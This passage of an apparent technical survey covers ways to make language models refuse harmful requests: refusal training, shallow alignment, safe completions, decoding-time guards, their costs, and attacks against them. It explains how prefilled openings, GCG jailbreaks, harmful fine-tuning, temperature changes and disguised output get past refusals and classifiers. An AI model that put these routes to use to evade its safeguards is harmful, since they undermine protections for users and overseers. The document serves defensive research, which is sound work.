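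They offer two kinds of guarantee. The first is a limit on risk. The system answers a set of calibration prompts, the classifier scores each answer from 0 (safe) to 1 (unsafe), and a formula turns the average score into an upper bound on the risk. For example, with an average of 0.05 over 500 prompts, the bound would be about 0.07 at 90% confidence. An operator can also choose a limit first, such as 0.10, and then find settings that stay below it.

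The guarantee covers the average score over many prompts, so any single answer can still be harmful. As with value-filtered decoding, it holds only for prompts that resemble the calibration set. Most importantly, it bounds the classifier's score, not actual harm, so a dangerous answer that the classifier misses counts as safe in both the calibration and the guarantee.

The second guarantee is that, without the random disturbances, the system's answers follow the same distribution as the large model's answers that pass the classifier. This can't be true in general. Suppose an answer has two claims, and the first is A or B with equal probability. After A, the second claim is always safe, while after B it is safe one time in ten. Of the complete answers that pass, 0.5/(0.5 + 0.05), or 91%, start with A. But C-SafeGen accepts the first claim before the second is generated, and then rewrites only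 the second, so half of its answers start with B. To correct this, the system would need a forecast of how the answer will continue, as in ProbGuard or a value function.

On AdvBench and JailbreakBench with GCG attacks, C-SafeGen had the lowest average risk of the six methods tested, which included SafeDecoding and choosing the safest of ten complete answers. The measured risk also stayed below the calculated bounds. But the same classifier chose which claims to rewrite and scored the risk, so a low score was close to certain. An independent judge would need to assess the answers to show how much harm the rewriting prevents.

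## Training the large model itself to refuse

Developers can train the large model to refuse harmful requests itself instead of using a guard. This needs no second model at run time, and the most capable model in the system judges the request. That should help with disguised requests, which AlignBeam's small guard seemed to miss. Trained refusals are also part of the weights, so they work wherever someone runs the model, without each system having to include a guard.

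### How a model learns to refuse

In supervised training, the model receives a harmful request x with a refusal y, and training adjusts the weights to lower

−Σ log p(y_t | x, earlier tokens)

Supervised fine-tuning on harmful requests paired with refusals makes each token of the refusal more likely after such a request. Preference training uses comparisons instead. Direct preference optimization (DPO), for example, takes a safe and a harmful answer to the same request and makes the safe one more likely relative to the harmful one. In reinforcement learning, the model generates answers, a reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

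OpenAI also trains models to reason about a written policy before they answer, a method it calls deliberative alignment. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes the steps. A reasoning model receives a request and the relevant policy, and writes out its reasoning and an answer. A judge model discards unsafe answers. OpenAI then trains the large model on the request, reasoning and answer without the policy text, so the model has to learn the policy's content. After that, OpenAI trains the model further with reinforcement learning.

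### Why refusals depend on the opening

The evidence for shallow alignment comes from several experiments by Qi and colleagues on Llama-2-7B and Gemma-7B, with 330 harmful requests and GPT-4 as the judge. The safety-trained Llama opened with the refusal "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time, and the safety-trained Gemma opened with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time.

The researchers then made the versions without safety training begin their answers with "I apologize, but I cannot". The share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1% on Llama and from 85.4% to 1.0% on Gemma. Even a model without safety training tends to continue a refusal, because ordinary text usually does. Safety training can therefore appear to succeed by changing only the opening words of an answer.

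To test whether it does, they took harmful answers to the same requests and measured the KL divergence between the trained and untrained models at each token. The divergence was large over the first few tokens and much smaller after that. The safety-trained Llama model continued harmfully 42.1% of the time when given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and 57.0% of the time when given the first 40.

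Qi and colleagues attribute this to gaps in the training data. Human-written example answers don't begin with bomb-making instructions and then switch to a refusal. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening, so training rarely penalizes what would follow one. In the extreme case, the first harmful token has a probability of 0, and each later one has a probability of 1 given the tokens before it. The full harmful answer then has a probability of 0, but anyone who can supply the first token gets the rest.

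A model that fails to refuse may still detect the harm internally. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) describes inserting, partway through an answer, the marker that normally opens the model's turn. The model's internal state at that marker clearly separated harmful answers from harmless ones, and the separation improved as the answers got longer. Its state at the last ordinary token was much less informative. Part of the problem seems to be that the model's internal signal of harm doesn't affect what it writes.

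### Training a model to change course

Qi and colleagues' remedy was to add the missing examples. They built 256 training examples from a harmful request, a harmful answer and a refusal. Half the time, the refusal came straight after the request. Otherwise, it came after the first 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer, often in the middle of a sentence. Training minimized

0.2 · [−log p(refusal | request, start of harmful answer)] + 0.8 · [−log p(ordinary answer | ordinary request)]

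The first term covers only the refusal, so the model doesn't learn to write the harmful part. The second keeps the model's answers to ordinary requests close to its original ones. The table gives attack success rates on Llama-2-7B-Chat.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| GCG, the 330 requests | 36.5% | 18.4% |
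| GCG, AdvBench | 65.6% | 19.0% |
| Varied sampling settings, the 330 requests | 54.9% | 11.3% |
| Varied sampling settings, MaliciousInstruct | 84.3% | 1.0% |

On the 330 requests, the training worked best against supplied openings, which closely resemble the new examples. GCG still succeeded almost one time in five. On AlpacaEval, the model's win rate against an older model fell only from 51.8% to 49.5%, but that instruction-following test doesn't measure over-refusal.

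The remedy may also depend on the model already being fairly safe. *When Safety Becomes An Outlier* tried it on models without earlier safety training, using fixed refusal sentences. Harmful answers to AdvBench requests were more common than after ordinary training on the same sentences for Llama-3-8B (77.4% versus 41.9%) and Qwen2.5-7B (64.8% versus 49.3%), but less common for Mistral-7B (15.7% versus 23.9%). The paper suggests that harmful text in the training examples can encourage unsafe answers. Qi and colleagues started from a chat model that already refused nearly every plain harmful request, which may have prevented this.

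Preference training can also affect tokens further into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that a staged version suppressed unsafe tokens at positions 20 to 100 about 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO, averaged over three models.

### What training costs in helpfulness

The model uses the same weights for every request, so safety training can also change its answers to harmless ones. *CLEAR* (2026) measures this cost and tries to avoid it by applying the training only when a prompt looks risky. The system leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small correction to some of them, called a low-rank adapter, or LoRA. Each affected layer then computes

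h′ = (W + g · ΔW) · h

Here h is the list of numbers entering the layer, W is the original weight matrix, and ΔW is the correction. After the prompt and before the answer begins, a small network called the gate reads the large model's internal state and sets g once, to a value between 0 and 1. When g is 0, the model behaves as it did originally, and when g is 1, the safety training applies in full.

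The adapter learns only from harmful prompts paired with safe answers. The gate learns from about 260,000 labelled prompts, including jailbreaks and harmless prompts that look like jailbreaks. Training also penalizes the gate when it doesn't score a harmful prompt clearly higher than a harmless one. Without this penalty and the extra weight on deceptive prompts, the system refused more harmless requests and stopped fewer harmful ones.

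The table compares CLEAR with two kinds of global training on the same data. One changes all the weights, and the other keeps the adapter fully on for every prompt. All figures are percentages.

| Large model | Extra safety training | HarmBench attack success | Harmless XSTest prompts refused | GSM8K | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | None | 32.3 | 2.8 | 75.1 | 66.8 |
| | All weights | 2.0 | 10.8 | 66.3 | 63.9 |
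| | Adapter always on | 0.0 | 6.4 | 66.7 | 64.2 |
| | CLEAR | 0.5 | 4.8 | 73.5 | 63.6 |
| Gemma-2-2B-it | None | 9.5 | 4.8 | 46.5 | 56.7 |
| | All weights | 0.0 | 5.2 | 38.1 | 55.5 |
| | Adapter always on | 1.0 | 4.4 | 38.2 | 54.5 |
| | CLEAR | 0.0 | 9.6 | 41.6 | 55.4 |

On Llama, CLEAR scored 7.1 points higher on GSM8K than training all the weights. The adapter stopped every harmful answer there even without the gate, so the gate's benefit on Llama is in helpfulness. But CLEAR had the lowest MMLU score of the four Llama versions, and on Gemma it doubled the refusal rate for harmless prompts. If g were zero on all harmless prompts, the scores would match the original model's, so the gate must be at least partly switching on the adapter for some exam and arithmetic questions.

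The opposite error, giving a harmful prompt a low score, is more dangerous because the model then gets almost no extra protection. The HarmBench requests in this test were not disguised, so the 0.5% is not evidence of resistance to jailbreaks.

*SafeSteer* (Li, An and colleagues, 2026) limits training to certain tokens instead of certain requests. It uses activation steering to make a "teacher" from the large model itself. The method takes the difference between the model's internal states on harmful and harmless requests, and adds it to the model's state at every token. The resulting teacher refuses all requests, including harmless ones.

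The researchers then have the teacher refuse 160 harmless requests and record which tokens become much more likely than in the original model. The 50 tokens recorded most often are the safety tokens. If they look only at the first token of each refusal, the list contains words such as "I" and "Sorry". If they look at the first seven, it also includes "illegal", "unethical" and "harmful".

Finally, the large model writes answers to 100 harmful requests. At each token, training reduces this sum over the safety tokens S:

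Σ p(v) · log( p(v) / p_teacher(v) )

This is the usual KL divergence with the rest of the vocabulary left out. The probabilities of the other tokens can still change, because the model uses the same weights to compute all of them. Even so, the restriction helped, as training on the full vocabulary lowered the average score on mathematics and programming by a further 0.4 to 3.9 points, depending on the model.

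The table gives averages over seven sets of harmful requests and five tests of general ability.

| Large model | Attack success | General ability |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.9% → 0.9% | 71.7 → 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.6% → 1.5% | 68.9 → 69.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.3% → 4.1% | 63.6 → 62.9 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.8% → 3.5% | 63.6 → 63.2 |

The models kept most of their ability. The Llama models became only slightly safer, because all four already refused most of these requests. The main results don't include a test for over-refusal, which is a serious gap when the teacher also refuses harmless requests. Li and colleagues say the method needs only 100 harmful examples, but building the teacher takes another 160 harmful and 160 harmless ones.

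The token list also has to be right. When the researchers used the original Llama-3-8B's answers instead of the teacher's to find the tokens, the list was mostly paragraph breaks. Training on it raised attack success on JailbreakBench from 1% to 75%.

Results from other methods suggest that global training need not reduce general ability as much as it did in the CLEAR tests. BFPO, which mixes in a lot of general data, cut average attack success on Llama-3-8B from 3.8% to 2.5% and lowered general ability by only 0.6 points. But W-DOOR cut the same model's GSM8K score from 66.3% to 1.4%, so the loss seems to depend heavily on the data and settings. The CLEAR researchers trained only on safety conversations, which may explain much of the drop in arithmetic performance.

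### From refusals to safe completions

Training can also teach a model to give a safe, partial answer. OpenAI introduced this approach, called "safe completions", with GPT-5 in August 2025. Its o3 model had instead learned to refuse based on the user's apparent intent. Yuan and colleagues illustrate the problem with that method using two differently worded requests for the same details of a circuit for igniting fireworks. o3 answered one in full and refused the other.

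The new training teaches the model three kinds of response: a full answer, a general answer without dangerous detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. The policy also changed, and the test is now whether an answer would make harm materially easier. The model may therefore describe in general terms how car thieves work, for example, but it should still refuse if the user states an intention to cause harm.

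During reinforcement learning, one model scores the answer's helpfulness h from 0 to 1, another scores its safety s from 0 to 1, and the reward is

r = h · s

A clearly dangerous answer gets 0, however helpful it is. With invented scores, a bare refusal might get 0.1 × 1 = 0.1, and a refusal with useful alternatives 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. But a more helpful answer that slightly breaks the policy could get 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63, so the formula doesn't strictly enforce the policy. Yuan and colleagues nevertheless describe the aim as maximizing helpfulness within the policy.

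They used about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT to compare two models that differed only in this part of their training. Safe completions made answers safer when a request could have a good or bad purpose, and about equally safe when the request was openly malicious. Answers to malicious requests about crime and other illicit activity became slightly less safe. Helpfulness on malicious prompts rose by more than one point on a four-point scale, but a bare refusal gets the lowest score by definition, so some of that gain was guaranteed.

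Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of the new model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the refusal-trained model's. They found the new model's answer more helpful 53% of the time and the refusal-trained model's more helpful 30% of the time. This is good evidence that training can teach a model to do more than refuse, though OpenAI ran the tests itself and used ordinary traffic rather than prompts from determined attackers.

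The unsafe answers that remained were also less harmful. On 620 prompts related to biological weapons, judges rated 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers as moderately or highly harmful, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The two models differ in many other ways, so the reduction can't be attributed entirely to the change in safety training.

OpenAI still tests for safe completions, including for users under 18, in its October 2026 safety report, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna*. Researchers are pursuing the same goal with steering. The method in *ALTSTEER* (2026) keeps the refusal but steers the rest of the answer towards an explanation and constructive alternatives.

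### How later training erodes refusals

Developers often train a finished model further for a particular task, and this can undo its safety training. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful requests with harmful answers. Its attack success rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two updates to the weights, and to 87.9% after six. Training the original model on a harmless task, summarizing conversations, also raised the rate, to 23.4%.

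The largest changes were again in the first few tokens. Refusal training makes a harmful opening very unlikely, so a training example that starts that way produces a large error and a large update to the weights. Because safety depends so much on the opening, a few such updates are enough to undo it.

Fixed refusal sentences may add to the problem. According to *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, half of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's answers to harmful requests began with "I cannot provide information". Models learned a fixed refusal about as quickly as an unrelated fixed sentence, within roughly 100 training steps, which suggests that they were memorizing a string with little connection to the meaning of the request. The researchers therefore also trained models on answers that explain why each request is harmful. The table gives the share of harmful answers to AdvBench requests before and after training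 on 10,000 ordinary examples.

| Large model | Safety training used | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Fixed refusals | 49.3% | 74.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Explanations | 28.8% | 58.7% |
| Mistral-7B | Fixed refusals | 23.9% | 86.5% |
| Mistral-7B | Explanations | 10.5% | 70.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | Fixed refusals | 41.9% | 79.8% |
| Llama-3-8B | Explanations | 35.1% | 60.6% |

Models trained on explanations ended up safer, but much of that advantage was already there before the later training. With explanations, only Llama-3-8B clearly lost less safety during that training, and Qwen2.5-7B lost slightly more. Safety gains from preference training were no more durable. After DPO, a Mistral chat model gave almost no harmful answers, but further training on ordinary examples raised its harmful-answer rate to 75.4%.

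Whoever runs the later training can limit the damage. Qi and colleagues multiply each token's effect on the weights by

w = 2 / (1 + (p_new / p_original)^β)

Here p_new and p_original are the probabilities that the model being trained and the original model give to the token in the training example. The weight w starts at 1 and shrinks as the new probability rises above the original. β is 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest. If a token has become ten times as likely, w falls to 0.02 at the second token but only to 0.89 at the tenth. With this rule, training on the 100 harmful examples raised attack success only to 4.6%, compared with 88.9% for ordinary training in the same experiment. The rule reduced performance only slightly on two harmless tasks, but the GSM8K score after arithmetic training was 37.4%, compared with 41.7% without the rule.

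Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Few Tokens, Big Leverage*, train a model while keeping the probabilities of about 50 safety tokens close to the original model's throughout the answer. They first checked that these tokens matter by adding 5 to their logits in Qwen2.5-7B, a crude form of steering. Attack success fell from 33.5% to 0.5%, while adding 5 to the logits of 50 random tokens did not help. With their training method, attack success on HarmBench still ranged from 13.5% to 29.5% across their tests, and task accuracy was comparable to that of ordinary training.

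A separate guard avoids this erosion because training the large model doesn't change the guard's weights. The guard is most useful when a company lets customers train a model that stays on the company's servers. A customer's training may remove the model's refusals, by accident or on purpose, but the company still controls the guard. This protection works best when the guard is a separate model, such as SecDecoding's small pair or a text classifier. Guards that read the large model's internal state, such as CLEAR's gate or the guard in value-filtered decoding, were trained on the original model's state and may need retraining after the model changes.

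If the weights are public, whoever runs the model can leave out the guard without any training. Trained refusals take some work to remove, though 100 examples and six updates is not much. They also protect users when an operator downloads the model without thinking about safety, as long as the operator doesn't train it further.

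## What steering needs to run: time, memory and access

Later training of the large model doesn't change a guard that sits outside it, but the operator has to run the guard while the large model generates text. The time and memory this takes depend on how many models process each token, how large they are and how long they wait for one another.

### A simple cost model

A model with N parameters needs about 2N arithmetic operations to produce one token, a rule that Cunningham and colleagues use to compare their classifiers. A 70-billion-parameter model needs about 140 billion operations per token, and two 1-billion-parameter guards add 4 billion, or 3%. A safety-tuned copy of the large model, as in SafeDecoding, doubles the arithmetic only on the tokens it steers. If it steers two tokens of a 200-token answer, it adds 1%, plus the arithmetic needed for the copy to read the prompt.

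The delay can be much longer than the arithmetic suggests. The system can't choose a token until every model has returned its scores, and no model can start on the next token until the system has chosen this one. If the models take turns on the same hardware, the time per token is

t = t(large) + t(guard 1) + t(guard 2) + t(combining the scores)

Running the models in parallel reduces the first three terms to the largest of them, but the scores then have to be sent between processors at every token. Small models are also slower than their size suggests, because a network computes its layers in sequence and each layer takes some minimum time. Llama-3-70B has 80 layers and Llama-3.2-1B has 16, so using two of the 1B models as guards adds 40% more layers, though only 3% more arithmetic.

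At two bytes per parameter, the large model's weights take up 140 gigabytes of memory and the two guards' weights take up 4 gigabytes. Each model also keeps a cache, a record of every earlier token that saves it from processing the whole text again. Llama-3-70B stores about 0.33 megabytes per token and Llama-3.2-1B about a tenth of that, so two guards add 20% to the cache. With 100 conversations of 10,000 tokens each, the guards' caches take up about 66 gigabytes, far more than their weights.

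Guards that score candidate tokens by value add a different kind of work. In value-filtered decoding, the guard reads the large model's hidden state after a candidate, so the large model has to process the candidate first. The first candidate adds almost no computation, because the large model would have to process an accepted token anyway to predict the next one. After a rejection, the system draws up to 39 more candidates and processes them as a batch. A full batch takes 39 times the arithmetic of a normal token, but on an idle GPU it may take little longer than one extra pass, because the GPU reads the weights from memory only once for the whole batch. On a busy server, the same arithmetic takes capacity away from other users.

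### When the guard also drafts

A guard can save time if it drafts tokens for the large model to check. Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding (SSD) drafts three at a time. Suppose each draft matches the system's choice with probability m, and a guard pass takes a fraction c of the time of a large-model pass. A round then produces 1 + m + m² tokens on average, because each mismatch ends the round. The time per token, relative to the large model alone, is

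(1 + 3c) / (1 + m + m²)

With c at 0.15, this gives 0.59 if 80% of drafts match, 0.83 if half match and 1.17 if only 20% match. SSD should therefore be slowest when the two models disagree, as they often do at the start of a jailbreak.

Accepting drafts more loosely would save more time, but it can undo refusals. To prevent this, Zhang, Wang and colleagues propose SecureSD, which checks early drafts strictly and later ones less strictly. The strict checks add little time because they cover so few tokens.

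### Measured costs

The published figures measure different things, so the table gives the basis for each. Figures below 1 mean that the defence made generation faster.

| System | Reported cost | Measured on |
|---|---|---|
| SSD | 0.71 to 0.92 times normal time per token | Vicuna-7B, Llama2-7b and Llama2-13b |
| SafeDecoding | 1.02 to 1.07 times | the same three models |
| SafeDecoding | 1.2 and 2.4 times | Qwen2-72B and Llama3-70B |
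| SecDecoding, without drafting | 1.5 and 3.1 times | Qwen2-72B and Llama3-70B |
| SecDecoding, with drafting | 0.66 and 1.0 times | Qwen2-72B and Llama3-70B |
| AlignBeam, one candidate | about 2 times normal time per answer | models of 7 to 8 billion parameters |
| AlignBeam, three candidates | 4.6 to 6.6 times | models of 7 to 8 billion parameters |
| Value-filtered decoding | 1.1 to 1.5 times its own weakest setting | Mistral-7B, HH-RLHF prompts |
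| Constitutional Classifiers | 23% more computation | Anthropic's 2025 system |
| Constitutional Classifiers++ | about 1% more computation | Anthropic's 2026 system |

Wang, Zhu and Cheng timed SSD on ten prompts from each of five collections, three of which contain harmful prompts. SSD saved the most time on Llama2-13b, the largest model, as the formula predicts when the guard stays the same size.

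SecDecoding's pair of small models adds only 3% to 4% to the arithmetic, but without drafting, the time per token rose by about half on one large model and tripled on the other. The small models' extra layers can't explain a tripling either, so much of the delay probably came from research software that was not built for speed. Even without steering, the two large models produced only 3.7 and 7.2 tokens per second.

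With the tuned small model drafting tokens for speculative decoding, SecDecoding ran 1.51 times as fast as the undefended Qwen2-72B and as fast as the undefended Llama3-70B. But Wang, Liu and colleagues don't list speculative decoding as part of the undefended baseline. Speculative decoding would also speed up the large model without a guard, so an operator who already uses it should expect a smaller speedup from SecDecoding, or a slowdown.

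They also call this speed-up lossless, meaning that drafting doesn't change the steered output. Their printed algorithm wouldn't guarantee this, because it doesn't draw a replacement after rejecting a token. It also adds differences between probabilities, whereas the method adds differences between logits. The working code may differ from the printed version.

AlignBeam's timings also seem to reflect unoptimized software. Chawla and colleagues timed whole answers to HarmBench requests on a single GPU. Llama-3.1-8B took 3.3 seconds without steering and 16.9 seconds with three candidates. Completing the candidates took about 69% of the steered time, or 3.5 times as long as an unsteered answer, which suggests the system wrote them one after another. Writing them as a batch would shorten the wait.

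Another 30% of the time, about five seconds, was spent extending the three openings by five tokens each. That is a third of a second per token, roughly 15 times the normal time if unsteered answers ran to the 150-token limit. A 3-billion-parameter guard shouldn't take that long. With one candidate and three steered tokens, AlignBeam keeps about 80% of its safety gain and takes about twice the normal time. The upper end of the range reported for three candidates, 6.6 times the normal time, is doubtful because the listed times for DeepSeek-Math, 5.6 and 25.8 seconds, give a ratio of 4.6.

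Chawla and colleagues list similar slowdowns for Llama Guard, between 3.9 and 6.0 times, and conclude that AlignBeam's slowdown is typical of such defences. But they ran Llama Guard with three candidate answers too. A filter that reads one prompt or one answer should add much less delay.

The speed of value-filtered decoding depends on how many safe answers the operator allows it to interrupt. On HH-RLHF prompts, Einbinder and colleagues measured 68.9 tokens per second at an allowance of 5%, 61.7 at 45% and 44.7 at 85%. The 45% allowance clearly improved safety and took about 12% more time than the 5% allowance, which did not improve it. These timings have no unsteered baseline. The researchers also built a faster version for vLLM, a widely used program for serving models. Its speed was similar at allowances of 5% and 85% but fell as the number of candidates rose.

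### Cheaper signals from inside the large model

Anthropic's classifiers now need less computation because only the 5.5% of traffic that the probe inside the large model flags reaches the full classifier. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier needs 8 billion. The final system uses 3.5% as much computation as the older design, which had separate prompt and answer classifiers. If the older design adds 23% to the computation needed to run Claude, the new one adds 0.8%, which is consistent with Anthropic's figure of about 1%.

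An operator could use a probe to switch on steering in the same way. If 5.5% of traffic went to a guard that tripled the time per token, the average time per token would rise by 11%. The time saved would depend on the probe detecting a risky request early enough for the guard to steer the answer.

Qwen3.5 and several other recent models already contain a small network that could provide such a signal. This network, called a drafting head, is often a single extra layer that guesses upcoming tokens from the large model's hidden states. *Speculative Probing* (Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov, 2026) turns the head into a classifier. It gives the head a learned vector in place of the next token, then converts a weighted sum of the head's output into the probability that the text is unsafe. The simplest version trains only the vector and the weights of the sum, about 8,200 numbers for Qwen3.5-9B.

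The head caches the text while drafting, so classifying it takes one pass through one layer. The researchers estimate from formulas, not timings, that each additional classifier adds less than 1% overhead. The table shows accuracy on 500 multilingual prompts, about half of them unsafe. The range covers versions with one, two or five learned vectors.

| Classifier | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Drafting head, Qwen3.5-4B | 74.5% to 76.2% |
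| Drafting head, Qwen3.5-9B | 76.2% to 78.2% |
| Drafting head, Qwen3.5-27B | 76.2% to 78.2% |
| Drafting head, MiniCPM4.1-8B | 64.2% to 65.8% |
| Qwen3Guard, 8 billion parameters | 74.5% |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion parameters | 67.3% |

The comparison favours the drafting heads, because they trained on 10,000 prompts from the same collection as the test. The gap to Qwen3Guard is also small for a test of 500 prompts. One of the heads did just as well on a different collection, at 79.0%, so it had learned more than patterns specific to its training data. An error rate above 20% is too high for blocking requests, but it might be acceptable for choosing which ones to check more closely.

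This classifier judges the text as a whole and doesn't steer. It also reads only tokens that the large model has already accepted, so it would need changes before it could help choose between candidates.

### Who can run a guard

The main practical limit on steering is access to the large model.

| Method | What the operator needs from the large model |
|---|---|
| Text classifiers, GuardAdvisor | The text |
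| ProbGuard | The 50 most likely next tokens and their probabilities |
| AlignBeam | Probabilities for the guard's candidate tokens, and control over which token comes next |
| Proxy tuning, SecDecoding, SSD | Logits or probabilities, control over the next token, and usually a shared vocabulary |
| SafeDecoding | The same, plus a safety-tuned copy of the model |
| Value-filtered decoding, internal probes | Hidden states |

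The need for a shared vocabulary is less strict for SecDecoding than for SSD. Wang, Liu and colleagues also used a Llama pair to steer Qwen2 models, splitting each guard token's probability among the matching pieces in Qwen2's vocabulary. The average attack success rate with the Llama pair was 3% on Qwen2-7B and 5% on Qwen2-72B, compared with 1% and 8% with a Qwen2 pair. They warn that if the guard and the large model tend to use different refusal words, steering can lower the probability of both.

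The company that serves a model has everything in the table, and so does anyone who runs a model with public weights and can change the serving software. Software that only lets them adjust the logits is enough for proxy tuning, but value-filtered decoding also has to read hidden states and test several candidates. SSD requires replacing the rule that accepts or rejects drafts.

A customer whose interface returns only text can't use any of these steering methods, but can still filter prompts and answers or add advice to the prompt.

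Some interfaces also return a few token probabilities, which allows a slow form of steering. Wang, Liu and colleagues used the five most likely tokens in their GPT-3.5 test, though its printed results are unreliable. For each token of the answer, the customer has to request the probabilities, adjust them, add the chosen token to the text and send the whole text back. For a 1,000-token prompt and a 300-token answer, the interface would process about 345,000 input tokens instead of 1,000, unless it stored the earlier text. If none of the five tokens begins a refusal, the guard may have no safe token to promote.

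Steering only the opening of an answer would avoid most of those requests, but the interface would have to let the customer supply the first words. Prefilling attacks use the same feature, so a provider has good reason to disable it.

### Models that reason before they answer

Many models now write a long chain of reasoning before the answer, and users may see only the answer. Steering every token then adds a lot of time. If a model writes 5,000 tokens of reasoning and a 300-token answer, a guard that increases the time per token by 48% adds as much time as generating 2,544 more tokens without the guard. Steering only the answer would add as much time as generating 144 more.

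Reasoning also causes problems for guards that act mainly on the first tokens. In a reasoning model, those tokens begin the reasoning, where a refusal phrase has much less effect on the final answer. By the time the answer starts, SecDecoding's strength has usually faded to nothing and SSD's threshold has reached zero. Both systems would need to restart their token counts when the answer begins.

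In the *SafeSpec* tests, SafeDecoding, which steers only the first two tokens, barely helped Qwen3-32B against the attack that tampers with the reasoning. SafeSpec, which checks every step, did much better on average across the attacks. This suggests that a guard should keep working after the first few tokens. But the two systems differ in many other ways, and the results don't separate the benefit of steering the reasoning from the benefit of steering the answer.

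If the effect of safety training peaks near the decision, as in the *ShallowDefend* model, a guard might be most useful at the point in the reasoning where the large model decides whether to help. Steering only there would take a fraction of the computation needed to steer throughout.

Finding that point requires a guard that can follow long reasoning. Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov trained drafting heads to recognize two features of reasoning texts up to about 8,000 tokens long. On the Qwen3.5 models, the heads detected pointless repetition with 87.5% to 91.5% accuracy and distinguished reasoning that explores several hypotheses from a single line of argument with 81.5% to 85.0% accuracy. Neither feature is about safety, but the results show that a very small classifier can detect the structure of a long chain of reasoning.

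Judging the safety of a model's reasoning is harder, because the model may describe a danger in detail while working out why it should refuse. A guard that penalizes harmful-looking text would interrupt this reasoning. A value function is better suited to it because it predicts whether the final answer will be safe. Long reasoning still gives a noisy guard more chances to produce a low score by mistake. Value-filtered decoding sets its threshold from the lowest score in each safe text, so longer texts would probably force a lower threshold and a weaker filter.

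Steering the reasoning could also hide the signs of misbehaviour that developers monitor it for. A guard might make suspicious words less likely but leave the harmful answer unchanged. Steering only the answer avoids this risk, but the guard may then have to work against a conclusion the model has already reached.

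## When an adversary writes the prompt

Most attack success rates in the steering experiments come from fixed sets of prompts, which don't change in response to the guard. A determined adversary would learn from each refusal and keep changing the request until a version worked. How well steering resists such an adversary depends largely on what the adversary controls.

### What the adversary controls

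| The adversary controls | Typical situation | Consequence for steering |
|---|---|---|
| The prompt | A public chat service | The guard runs, but it reads text the adversary chose |
| The prompt and the opening of the answer | An interface that lets customers supply the first words | A guard that learned to refuse only at the start comes too late |
| The prompt and the decoding settings | An interface with an adjustable temperature | Steering loses some of its force |
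| The weights | A downloaded model | The adversary can run the model without the guard |

A user who can set the temperature can undo some of the guard's steering. In the three-token example, steering at strength 1 cut the probability of "Sure" from 70% to about 6%. If the user sets the temperature to 2 and the system applies it after the guard's changes, that probability rises to 17%. An operator can prevent this by limiting the range of temperatures. Research cited by Wang, Liu and colleagues suggests that the same arithmetic with an unsafe small model can make a large one less safe, so the operator has to keep control of decoding.

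AlignBeam's guard is a public Qwen model, so an adversary can download it and test prompts on it in private. Keeping the guard's weights secret would make this harder, though testing on a similar public model might still help the adversary.

The usual adversary on a chat service controls only the prompt. There are three main reasons to doubt that a small guard would stop them.

### Shared mistakes

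The guard reads the same prompt as the large model, so the same disguise may fool both. The chance that both fail is

P(both fail) = P(large model fails) · P(guard fails | large model fails)

Suppose a jailbreak gets past the large model 20% of the time and past the guard 10% of the time. If their mistakes are unrelated, both fail 2% of the time. If the guard fails only on prompts that also get past the large model, both fail 10% of the time, and the guard catches only half of the large model's failures instead of 90% of them.

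Separate training should make shared mistakes less likely. Wang, Zhu and Cheng argue that their large models, though more capable than the guard, rely on refusing in the first few tokens, while the guard has learned to recover from a bad start. Their prefilling tests support this. The small TinyLlama guard stopped most of the attacks that got past SafeDecoding's full-size guard, which suggests that the guard's training mattered more than its size.

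Training the two models separately helps less against an adversary who knows about both, because they can look for a prompt that fools both at once. This is presumably harder than fooling one, but measuring how much harder would require attacking the complete system.

### Requests the guard doesn't understand

A small model may also fail to recognise a disguised request that the large model understands. The result depends on the design. In SecDecoding, if both small models miss the danger, they agree and the steering switches off. Similarly, a value function that rates every token as safe removes none of them.

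AlignBeam can do worse than that because it mixes in the guard's own predictions. A guard that mistakes a harmful request for a harmless one will favour "Sure" and make the large model more likely to comply. This may be why AlignBeam made a safety-trained Llama model less safe on disguised requests.

Even when a request is disguised, a small guard may recognise harmful instructions once the large model starts to write them in plain language. But this only helps if the guard is still active at that point and can redirect the answer. SecDecoding's effect has nearly faded out by token 100, and AlignBeam normally stops after six tokens. An adversary can also ask for the answer in disguised form, as some attackers did to get past Anthropic's earlier classifiers.

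### Harm that comes later in the answer

Steering only the opening leaves the rest of the text unguarded. Chawla and colleagues list this among AlignBeam's limitations and suggest steering a longer opening or varying the steering strength with the prompt.

This gap matters little when one early decision to help or refuse determines the whole answer. It matters more when the answer starts harmlessly and turns dangerous later, because a harmless start doesn't trigger the guard to steer the first few tokens towards a refusal.

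Steering the whole answer would close this gap, but it takes longer and can make the model refuse more harmless requests. Steering only the opening and using a streaming classifier to check the rest would take less time. The AlignBeam tests report no results for either option. They used only single-message prompts of at most 200 tokens, so they also exclude attacks spread over several messages.

### Two retests from 2026

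Independent tests are useful here because a system's developers are rarely the ones who look hardest for its weaknesses. In *TERM*, Dang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) retested two decoding-time methods, ROSE and Self-CD. Both use subtraction, as DExperts does, but instead of using a small guard, they run the large model under two different instructions and use the difference between its predictions. Self-CD is mainly meant to reduce over-refusal, so there is less reason to expect it to resist jailbreaks.

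The table gives averages over seven kinds of attack and two sets of harmless prompts.

| Large model | Measure | No defence | ROSE | Self-CD | TERM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
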